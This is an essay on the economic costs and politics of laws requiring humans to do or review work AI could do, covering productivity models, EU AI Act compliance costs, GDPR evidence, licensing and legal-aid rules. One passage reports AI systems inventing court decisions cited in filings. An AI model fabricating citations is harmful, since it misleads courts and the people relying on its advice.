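Both inputs are easy to overstate. The share r should include only tasks that AI would otherwise take over, so a rule that judges must be human loses no output as long as courts would choose human judges anyway. If a law lets software do the work but requires a person to review it, c is only the cost of the review. Suppose mandates cover tasks that make up 2% of costs, and AI would make those tasks 30% cheaper. Reserving them for people would lose 0.6% of output, or about $190 billion a year in the roughly $31 trillion American economy. If the law required only a review, and the review cost a third of what AI saved, the loss would be about $60 billion.

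Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the theorem to forecast the total gain from AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 14.4% of their cost on average. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise over the decade in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. When they instead compared AI with past technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

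If mandates blocked a tenth of the output gain from AI, the loss after ten years would be about 0.07% of output on Acemoglu's forecast and 0.7% on Aghion and Bunel's. In today's economy, that is about $20 billion or $220 billion a year. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and nobody has measured the real fraction.

These forecasts date from 2024, and Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early AI tools for writing and customer service. AI has improved a great deal since then, and newer estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year for the United States. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic, which sells the AI system Claude, estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year based on records of how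 people use Claude.

Filippucci and colleagues expect the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. Mandates are common in some of these, such as medicine and insurance, so they could block a larger part of the gain than the reserved tasks' share of costs suggests. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's forecast leaves out AI's effect on research, which could be very large, but mandates would probably block little of that gain because few apply to research.

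### When the reserved task becomes the bottleneck

Hulten's theorem uses today's cost shares, so it works well for small changes in technology but less well for large ones, which alter those shares. If machines make nearly everything else cheap, a task that still needs a person can grow from a small share of costs to a large one.

How much output is lost when a task is reserved for people depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is necessary, so a hospital with unlimited free test results still needs someone to perform surgery. Economists call a task a weak link if it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people with a desktop computer now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in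 the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) offers some evidence that the elasticity is below one. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have used so much more of it that its share rose.

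An elasticity of one half makes the arithmetic simple. Set today's output at 1, and suppose machines multiply the output of every unreserved task by m. Total output becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/m}$$

As m grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and output approaches 1/r. If people must do tasks that make up half of all costs, output can at most double, even if machines do everything else for free. If the reserved share is 10%, output can rise at most tenfold, and if it is 2%, fiftyfold.

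Those limits assume that the same number of people keep doing the reserved tasks. In practice, some workers whose jobs machines take over would move into the reserved work. If labor were the only cost and anyone could do that work, a reserved share (r) of 10% would mean that ten times as many people could do it, and the limit would be 1/r² instead of 1/r. Where a mandate also requires a license, fewer people can move, so the limit is closer to 1/r.

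The table gives the maximum multiple of today's output. It includes an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use as their main assumption.

| Share of costs reserved | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 2% | 50 | 2,500 | 5.3 | 267 |

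The cost of a mandate that keeps AI out of 2% of tasks is the difference in output between an economy with that mandate and one in which AI multiplies productivity equally in every task. The limits above don't measure this cost, since machines are never free. The next table shows the comparison for an elasticity of one half.

| Productivity of tasks open to AI | Output lost if workers stay | Output lost if workers move | Share of workers in reserved tasks, if they move |
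|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times today's | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2 times | 2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 10 times | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 times | 66% | 28% | 17% |

In the first row, Hulten's theorem gives nearly the right answer. Productivity of 1.25 times today's means a saving of 20%, and 20% of a 2% cost share is 0.4%. But with today's cost shares, the theorem's estimate can never exceed 2%, because nobody can save more than the whole cost of a task. By the last row, the true loss is at least fourteen times that. The same small mandate reduces output only slightly while AI is modestly useful, but by a great deal if AI becomes vastly more productive than people.

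The later rows also assume that the mandate is the only thing keeping people at work. Suppose instead that AI can't do tasks that make up 30% of costs and makes everything else free. A mandate covering another 2% of costs raises the human share to 32%. If workers stay where they are, the limit on output falls from 3.3 times today's level to 3.1, a loss of about 6%. The loss is smaller here because the tasks AI can't do would limit output even without the mandate.

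### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if American businesses had not let machines take over any more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. In the March 2026 draft of their paper, this freeze removes at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023. TFP actually rose by about 140% over that period, and under the freeze it would have risen by about 12%.

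The reason is that machines have improved faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. An economy benefits from that difference only in proportion to the share of its costs that goes to machines. Under the freeze, machines become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of costs falls to almost nothing by 2023, compared with an actual 42%, and further improvement hardly matters.

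The 87% depends heavily on the elasticity and on how quickly machines took over tasks. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. With 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge when machines began doing them. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum difference between how fast machines and people improved drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The loss is proportional to that difference, so the calculation would no longer establish that the freeze did much harm.

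A human-role mandate is also far narrower than the freeze. By ChatGPT's count, machines did a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the freeze reserves nearly half of all tasks for people, in every industry, for 73 years. Most mandates reserve a few tasks in one industry, and many let the machine do the work as long as a person approves it. Customers can switch to something the mandate doesn't cover.

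Jones and Tonetti's results for single industries are a closer comparison. A freeze in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of TFP growth in computer manufacturing over the next 30 years, 50% in retail and 57% in motor vehicles. The retail loss is 0.8 points a year. If an industry with the same loss made up 5% of the economy, the national loss would be 0.04 points a year by Hulten's theorem, or about 1.2% of output after 30 years. This estimate assumes a freeze on every task in the industry, whereas a rule like Rhode Island's on staffed checkouts affects only one.

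### One check at the end or a check at every step

These estimates treat tasks as separate items, but much work is a sequence in which each step uses the result of the one before. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model what happens when AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI runs the whole chain again. The expected staff time is

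$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

Here t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the probability that the AI gets one step right. A longer chain fails more often, but in the model a person checks each attempt only once, and the check takes the same time whether the chain has two steps or ten.

Suppose an insurer handles a claim in five steps: extracting the facts, finding the policy terms, comparing the treatment with medical guidelines, calculating the payment and drafting the letter. A person needs 30 minutes for each step. An AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and a check takes 10 minutes.

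| Arrangement | Staff minutes per claim | Claims per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| A person does every step | 150 | 3 |
| AI, with a check at every step | 53 | 9 |
| AI, with checks after steps three and five | 23 | 21 |
| AI, with one check at the end | 13 | 37 |

A worker who uses AI and checks every step is still almost three times as productive as one working without AI. But that worker handles only about a quarter as many claims as they could with one final check. A law like Washington's on physician review of denials would add little to the lost output if the insurer already paid a physician to make the final check.

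If the AI's success rate is below about 67% per step, checking every step takes less time than a single check, because a long chain fails so often. An insurer would then choose to check every step even if no law required it. At a 99% success rate, checking every step takes almost five times as long as a single check. The extra time added by a law requiring step-by-step checks therefore grows as AI improves.

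Reserving one step for a person can make a task take much longer, even if the person does that step better. Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example. The first step takes a person 25 units of time, and AI does it reliably. The middle step takes a person 6 units, and AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, so a person is the better choice for that step alone. But the whole task takes 15.6 units if AI does all three steps with one check at the end, and 35.4 if people do the first two. A law reserving only the middle step would break this chain of AI steps and more than double the time required.

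Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people hand to AI tend to sit next to each other, and that AI does less of the work where the steps suited to it are scattered. This is consistent with the model, though it doesn't show what a law would do. For part of the analysis, they also had to use a language model to generate the order of the steps.

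The model assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a bad result, which favors the single final check. A reviewer who reads only the final letter may not notice that the AI looked up the wrong policy in step two. In the example, checking each step would take less time overall if the final check had to last more than about 41 minutes to catch such mistakes. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer as chains grow, but they argue that chaining still saves time if the added checking is quicker than doing the extra step separately.

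*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI takes on longer and more complex work, checking that work will become the main constraint, because automation gets cheaper while expert time stays scarce. It also predicts that firms will respond by using unchecked output and letting hidden risks build up. If so, a mandatory final check would become more expensive relative to the rest of the work, but part of the savings from dropping it would come from ignoring those risks.

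### Published figures

The best-known dollar figure comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. His *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues that Congress should override state AI laws. The $600 billion is an estimate of what the federal budget would gain over ten years, not of lost output, and it covers state AI laws of every kind, including those that don't reserve anything for a person.

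Most of the total is $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and multiplied the added GDP by 17.3%, the share of GDP the government usually collects. This attributes the entire gain to overriding state laws, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while those laws remained in force.

The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. For this part, Wagener makes a much milder assumption, that the override would increase the use of AI by 20%. Crediting the override with only 20% of the tax revenue as well would reduce the $561 billion to about $112 billion. That figure still depends on the assumed 20%, and human-role mandates would account for only part of it.

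The policy brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* projects that, in countries such as the United States, AI will add 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly and 1.3 if they adopt it fast. The difference adds up to about 9% of output over ten years, which is roughly the most that could be lost to slow adoption within this forecast, whatever the reason for it. If mandates explained a tenth of the difference, they would reduce output by about 0.9%.

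More elaborate models don't yet estimate the output lost to these requirements. Epoch AI, a research institute, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. Users can change how strongly human and AI tasks depend on each other, and whether displaced workers find other work or leave the labor force. But GATE leaves out regulation that restricts the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges. Epoch AI lists such regulation as a possible addition to later versions.

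### Is the law what holds output back?

A mandate reduces output only if firms would otherwise have automated the task. The FDA approved a program for diabetic eye disease, for example, but it was little used for years. Demirer and colleagues' model suggests why firms in general might wait. Slightly better AI often changes nothing until it can reliably do a longer chain of tasks, and then a firm reorganizes much of its work at once. Repealing a mandate might therefore gain nothing before that point but a great deal after it, so a study of the mandate's costs today may be a poor guide to its costs in five years.

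GDP also doesn't show who gains, and it leaves out any catastrophe that a mandate might help prevent. People who do the scarce tasks tend to earn more as everything else gets cheaper. In a February 2026 talk, Jones gave the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Jones argues that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, while automating all of them lowers wages. A mandate could therefore protect some workers' pay by reserving the last few tasks for them. Some of what customers lose would then go to those workers as income, and only the rest would be lost output.

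Some people who expect AI to automate nearly all work think weak-link models greatly understate its effects. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The essay also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, since AI could multiply the supply of labor, which has so far grown slowly. It argues that patterns from recent decades probably won't hold after the progress of the last few years.

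If these critics are right, tasks that only people can do would stop limiting output much sooner, but laws requiring human workers could become more costly. AI that can do every job would remove the technical bottlenecks and leave the legal ones. One of Jones and Tonetti's own simulations assumes that machines can never do 3% of tasks. The limit there is technological, but a permanent law would have the same effect in the model. If automation continues at its historical pace, that 3% makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. No real economy can have infinite income, but the simulation shows how a restriction that barely affects growth in one future could be the main limit on it in another.

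A legal bottleneck may also be easier to work around than a technical one. If the law requires a human supervisor for every truck but doesn't require one on board, one person might supervise fifty trucks from an office. An insurer that must keep a physician reviewer can try to cut a fifteen-minute review to one minute. Both changes would reduce the output lost to the mandate, but they could also turn the human role into the token review that defenders of mandates want to avoid.

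## Compliance costs, large firms and protected occupations

Some firms can absorb a mandate, or redesign their work around it, more easily than others. Critics argue that oversight duties favor large firms, because much of the expense is the same whatever a firm's size. They also claim regulatory capture, in which a rule serves the industry or profession it governs instead of the public.

### Fixed costs and staffing costs

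Suppose two insurers each build software to assess claims. The law requires them to document the software, test it and run a quality management system. This costs each company €200,000 a year. The law also requires a person to review every denial. Each insurer denies one claim in ten, and each review takes fifteen minutes of labour at €40 an hour.

| | Large insurer | Small insurer |
|---|---|---|
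| Claims a year | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Fixed duties, per claim | €0.20 | €10.00 |
| Review of denials, per claim | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Total per claim | €1.20 | €11.00 |

Per claim, the fixed duties cost the small insurer fifty times as much as the large one, while the review duty costs both the same. The critics' argument therefore holds for paperwork and testing, but the cost of a pure staffing duty grows with the number of claims, so it gives the large insurer no such advantage.

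A staffing duty can still favor established firms. The small insurer needs only 500 hours of review a year, which is too little for a full-time job, so it may have to pay a contractor more per hour. The duty is also hardest on a newcomer whose main advantage is that it employs few people. An old insurer with a department of reviewers already complies, so it can support the law at no expense to itself.

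The small insurer could instead buy its software from a supplier that spreads the fixed costs over many customers. That would solve the insurer's problem but also send more business to the largest suppliers.

### What the AI Act was expected to cost

The most detailed cost estimates for the EU's AI Act come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They estimated the cost of complying with five duties for a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop.

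| Duty | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| All five | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. The oversight item consists of a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400), €500 of software, and 27 hours of staff time to set up the arrangements and train people. Renda and colleagues warned that this item was hard to estimate because nobody yet knew what kind of oversight the law would require.

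The study's estimate includes almost no time for reviewing individual decisions. At its wage of €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year. An insurer that spends fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 denials a month needs 3,000 hours a year, or €96,000 at the same wage, and a physician would charge far more. The €7,764 figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of the design duties in Article 14, but not of review duties like Washington's.

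The costs that matter most for small firms are in addition to those of the five duties. Certifying one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Renda and colleagues thought these costs could keep some newcomers out of high-risk AI, though they expected only a moderate effect on small firms' survival.

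For the whole EU, they estimated that the five duties would cost €347 million to €726 million in 2025, assuming that a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems. Mueller estimated much higher costs in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes tight regulation of technology. The paper estimates that the law would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product.

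CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending, although most systems aren't high-risk. It also objected that he had ignored the testing and record-keeping that good companies do anyway. The first objection explains most of the gap, because treating every system as high-risk would by itself raise the study's upper estimate from €726 million to about €7.3 billion.

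Mueller had already said, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. This is a fair point because the 10% figure was an assumption. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would widen the study's range to roughly €170 million to €1.1 billion, and no plausible share would bring the total near €10.9 billion.

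Mueller's argument about small firms is stronger. The €400,000 appears to be the study's highest setup cost plus a year's maintenance. For a company with €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin, that would be 40% of one year's profit, a figure that Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, also used. In later years the cost would fall to about 7% of annual profit. Commission staff called it misleading to include the cost of a quality management system, because most companies that make AI already have one. But Renda and colleagues found that small firms are less likely to have one, so the Commission's answer is weakest for them.

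Neither side counted all the costs and benefits. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that adding up compliance costs leaves out higher prices for customers and any gain in public trust. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, was still using a €31 billion cost figure to argue for lighter rules on behalf of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE.

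### A delay and lighter paperwork

So far, the EU's 2026 simplification package has mainly postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, until at least December 2027.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so it doesn't have to work out what a phrase like "effective oversight" requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. *Making digital regulation work*, written before the delay, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to adopt one.

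The package also changes some of the fixed costs:

- Companies with fewer than 750 employees and €150 million in turnover now get relief that used to stop at smaller firms, including simpler technical documentation, as ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) explains.
- Smaller firms also get lighter quality management requirements and capped fines, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.
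- Machinery leaves the direct scope of the AI Act, though the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules. Where other product laws have similar requirements, the Commission can limit the overlap (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

When the Commission proposed the package, it estimated that extending the simplifications to more companies would save at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. That is at least 31% of what Renda and colleagues had expected all five duties to cost the whole EU, although record-keeping was only 15% of their total. Quality management, which their EU total excluded, may account for part of the difference. Otherwise, their cost estimate was too low or the Commission's estimate of the saving is too high.

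Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mostly gained time. That seems too harsh for fixed costs, since the changes address quality management, which was the largest one for a small firm. The criticism is fair for human oversight, because no small company is exempt from Article 14.

### What happened after the GDPR

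Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's high-risk rules affect competition. The closest precedent whose effects have been measured is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and also imposed large fixed costs on firms of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had largely disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

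In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites over a longer period. Google lost less business than its rivals and increased its market share in advertising and analytics. One explanation is that website owners who are unsure what the law requires trust a famous vendor to get it right. The same could happen with AI if hospitals can't judge whether a program meets Article 14 and so choose the best-known supplier.

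*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found larger losses in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of all apps to GDPR and found that half as many new apps arrived afterward. Its model implies that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

That last figure is the least secure. The law covered the whole European market at once, so the study relies heavily on timing, but Google was also removing low-quality apps in those years. Many of the apps that vanished had few users. The large loss in the model comes mainly from apps that were never built. The reasoning is that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer hits. The model also assigns no value to privacy.

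*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, profits fell by about 8% and sales by 2% at the companies exposed to it. Small technology companies were hurt most, while the largest had no significant loss. The researchers inferred each company's exposure from its country and industry, so anything else that hurt industries selling to Europe after 2018 could distort the result.

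Together, these studies make it likely that a broad law with high fixed costs hurts small firms more than large ones, at least for a while. They provide little evidence about human review. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a human role, but the studies measure the effects of the whole law, and consent rules and data handling probably explain most of those effects.

The fixed costs of a human-review mandate, which include writing procedures, training reviewers, keeping records of overrides and paying lawyers to interpret the rule, should have similar effects, but the cost of reviewers' hours should not. A legislature that wants human review without favoring large firms could therefore keep the procedure simple and publish a standard form. However, a simpler rule is also easier to satisfy with a token review.

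### Who asks for the rules

The capture argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry can ask the state for subsidies, but control over entry is often more valuable, because new entrants would soon share any subsidy. It can also ask the state to suppress substitutes. Software that does a professional's work is a substitute, so the theory predicts that professions will seek rules against it.

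The profession often wins because each member gains a lot and everyone else loses a little. If a rule transfers $100 million a year from 50 million customers to 10,000 professionals, each professional gains $10,000 and each customer loses $2, so only the professionals have a reason to hire a lobbyist.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added that groups acting out of self-interest usually need a respectable ally. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. The Teamsters and highway safety advocates formed a similar coalition behind California's first driverless-truck bill.

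A bootlegger's support for a rule doesn't prove the Baptist wrong. The Teamsters' interest in jobs, for example, is not evidence of how often driverless trucks crash. The theory does help predict how a rule will go wrong. A captured rule will probably require a licensed person rather than a demonstrably competent one, and its supporters will resist any test that software could pass.

In the 2000s, salons and kiosks in North Carolina began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. The state's dental licensing board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others in the business to stop. The US Supreme Court noted in 2015 that most of the complaints behind the letters were about low prices and few mentioned harm to customers. It held that the board had no automatic immunity from antitrust law, because the state hadn't actively supervised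 it.

Other licenses have saved lives. Anderson and colleagues found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that early American laws requiring midwives to hold a license reduced deaths in childbirth by several percent. Midwives also had an interest in limiting competition, so an occupation's self-interest doesn't show whether its license benefits the public.

### Two prices for licensing

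The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that challenges licensing rules in court, published two estimates of what licensing costs the United States. One is $6.2 billion to $7.1 billion a year in lost output, and the other is $183.9 billion to $197.3 billion a year in "misallocated resources." The second is almost thirty times the first, so quoting only one of them can make the problem look minor or very serious.

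Both figures are based on the same estimates. About 19% of American workers, or roughly 27 million people at the time, held a license, and licensing may have eliminated 1.8 million jobs. Dividing $183.9 billion among 27 million workers gives about $6,800 each, which is roughly the extra pay a license brings.

The smaller figure counts only the value lost from jobs that don't exist. Each job would have produced between almost nothing and nearly $6,800 more in value than the worker needed to be paid. The average is about $3,400, which across 1.8 million jobs comes to about $6.1 billion.

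The larger figure counts the extra pay of everyone who holds a license. The Institute for Justice itself describes this extra pay as a transfer of wealth from consumers to licensees. If a licensed barber charges $5 more for the same haircut, the $5 moves from the customer to the barber, and society as a whole loses nothing. The extra pay becomes a real loss only to the extent that people use up time and money to obtain it, for example on pointless courses or lobbying. The true cost therefore probably lies between the two figures, and the larger one is close to a maximum.

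A useless requirement to employ a human would waste more than a useless license does. A barber with an unnecessary license still cuts hair, but a reviewer who adds nothing to a program's answers does no useful work all day. The loss is everything the reviewer could have produced elsewhere, not just a premium.

Neither of the Institute for Justice's figures subtracts any benefit to customers. Morris Kleiner, who co-wrote that study, later did so with Evan Soltas in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023). They compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing a whole occupation raised hourly wages by about 15% and reduced employment by about 29%. Overall, workers and consumers lost 12% of the benefit they would otherwise have gained from the occupation.

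Consumers lost less from licensing than its critics usually assume, because their willingness to pay more for a licensed worker offset 80% of the increase in prices. Workers bore 70% of the net loss, because higher wages made up for only 60% of the cost of the required training.

If the average licensed worker loses, licensing can't simply be a case of a profession capturing regulation for its members' benefit. The likely winners are the schools that sell the required training and the people who already held the job when the law took effect, since new rules often exempt them from that training.

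Kleiner and Soltas's findings have two limits when applied to AI. They could study only occupations that some states license and others don't, so their results don't cover doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. They also compared licensed workers with unlicensed ones, and the two groups' prices differ modestly. If software can do a $300 task for $3, excluding it could cost customers far more than excluding an unlicensed worker does, even if customers value the license.

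### Legal help for people without lawyers

Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. People can almost always represent themselves in civil court and file their own papers, so Rinehart overstated the barrier by asking what use a superintelligent lawyer would be when a human one has to file the motion. The rules against unauthorized practice restrict who may advise people who represent themselves.

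Many people have no legal adviser. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) found that fewer than 10% of defendants in consumer debt lawsuits have a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them do. In the courts it examined, more than 70% of these cases ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded.

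Suppose a woman in New York is sued over a credit card she stopped using eight years ago. A website is allowed to tell her that the state limits how long creditors can wait before suing, because that is general information. She needs to know that her own debt looks too old and that she should check the box that says so, but a website that told her this would probably be giving legal advice.

The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give this kind of advice for free, using the state's standard answer form. It sued New York in 2022, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement against it. In September 2025 an appeals court threw out that order and told the judge to apply a less demanding test. A program that gave the same advice would raise the same free speech question.

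Legislatures can exempt software when they want to. In 1999 a federal judge stopped Texas sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, after a state committee on the unauthorized practice of law sued. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

Lawyers' groups have often opposed broader changes. When California's State Bar considered a test program for new kinds of legal services, trial lawyers fought it, and in 2022 the legislature restricted the bar's work on the idea. That year the American Bar Association also reaffirmed its opposition to letting nonlawyers own law firms, which makes it harder for technology companies to combine software with lawyers' advice. Companies such as LegalZoom have lobbied and sued for looser rules. Stigler's theory fits this pattern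 well, particularly because the people who would benefit from such changes rarely know in advance that they will be sued.

But lawyers aren't united. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court, with support from leaders of the state bar, opened a test program that lets people and companies other than law firms provide some legal services. The program's regulators recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services, although most of those services were provided before today's AI existed.

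### The harm these rules prevent

Bad legal advice can ruin people. Some immigrants have paid a "notario" who posed as a lawyer and filed the wrong application, which can lead to deportation. A licensed lawyer must keep a client's secrets, can be disbarred for misconduct, and can be sued for malpractice. Someone who relies on a chatbot may have none of these protections.

AI has also invented court decisions. Judges have fined lawyers for citing them since 2023, and by late 2025 researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed hundreds of cases worldwide involving such inventions, many of them brought or defended by people who represented themselves. The lawyers made this mistake despite being licensed, although licensing meant that the court had someone it could punish.

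There is little evidence that the rules prevent much harm. Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca, in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), surveyed the officials who enforce them, and about two thirds could not recall a case of serious public harm in the previous year. Complaints undercount the harm from bad advice, because people who receive it may never find out that it was bad. For the same reason, complaints also undercount the people who lose in court because nobody advised them.

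General consumer law can address some of the same harm. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer," of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and stop claiming such performance without evidence. This protected customers from unsupported advertising without reserving the work for lawyers, though only after people had paid for the product.

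The case for relaxing the rule depends on what the person stands to lose. A debt defendant who doesn't respond loses by default, so even imperfect advice on a standard form is likely to help someone who would otherwise not respond. An asylum seeker can lose far more from one wrong statement. A state could allow AI advice in debt and eviction cases, require the supplier to carry insurance and publish its error rates, and reserve immigration advice for lawyers and accredited specialists.

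Letting AI give legal advice may help less than supporters hope. Rinehart cites research finding that lawyers' advantage comes more from handling procedures and relationships with the court than from knowing the law. A program can learn procedures, but it can't yet negotiate in person with a landlord's lawyer on a tenant's behalf.

### Where AI companies stand

Most of the visible lobbying by large AI companies opposes mandates, although they would be expected to support mandates that mainly protected them. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate for overriding state AI laws, represents some of the largest technology companies. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation.

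A rule that requires a physician to review every denial of coverage makes AI software less valuable to an insurer, so it reduces what an AI company can charge. The same company could still favor rules about who may build AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful AI models, which would have burdened OpenAI's smaller competitors more than OpenAI. Large AI firms are plausible bootleggers for rules of that kind, but the likelier bootleggers for human-role mandates are professions, unions and established employers.

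Defenders also point out that lawmakers can exempt small firms, as the EU has partly done. Exemptions reduce the disadvantage from fixed costs, but they leave small firms' customers and workers with less protection, and being fired by mistake is just as harmful when the employer is small. Firms close to the threshold may also avoid growing past it. Since staffing costs already vary with volume, it is better to exempt small firms from the paperwork but still require the review.

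A more serious reply is that removing human roles could replace many small monopolies with a few very large ones. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, found broad concern that AI markets tend toward concentration. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. Korinek and Vipra, whom the review cites, compare such models to natural monopolies and warn that suppliers could extend their power into industries that depend on the models, though they note that competition is still intense.

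American lawyers charge more because of licensing, but there are more than a million of them, and a client who distrusts one can hire another. If three AI companies supplied nearly all legal advice, one of them could alter the advice given to millions of people overnight by changing its model. It could also raise its prices once clients no longer had human lawyers to turn to.

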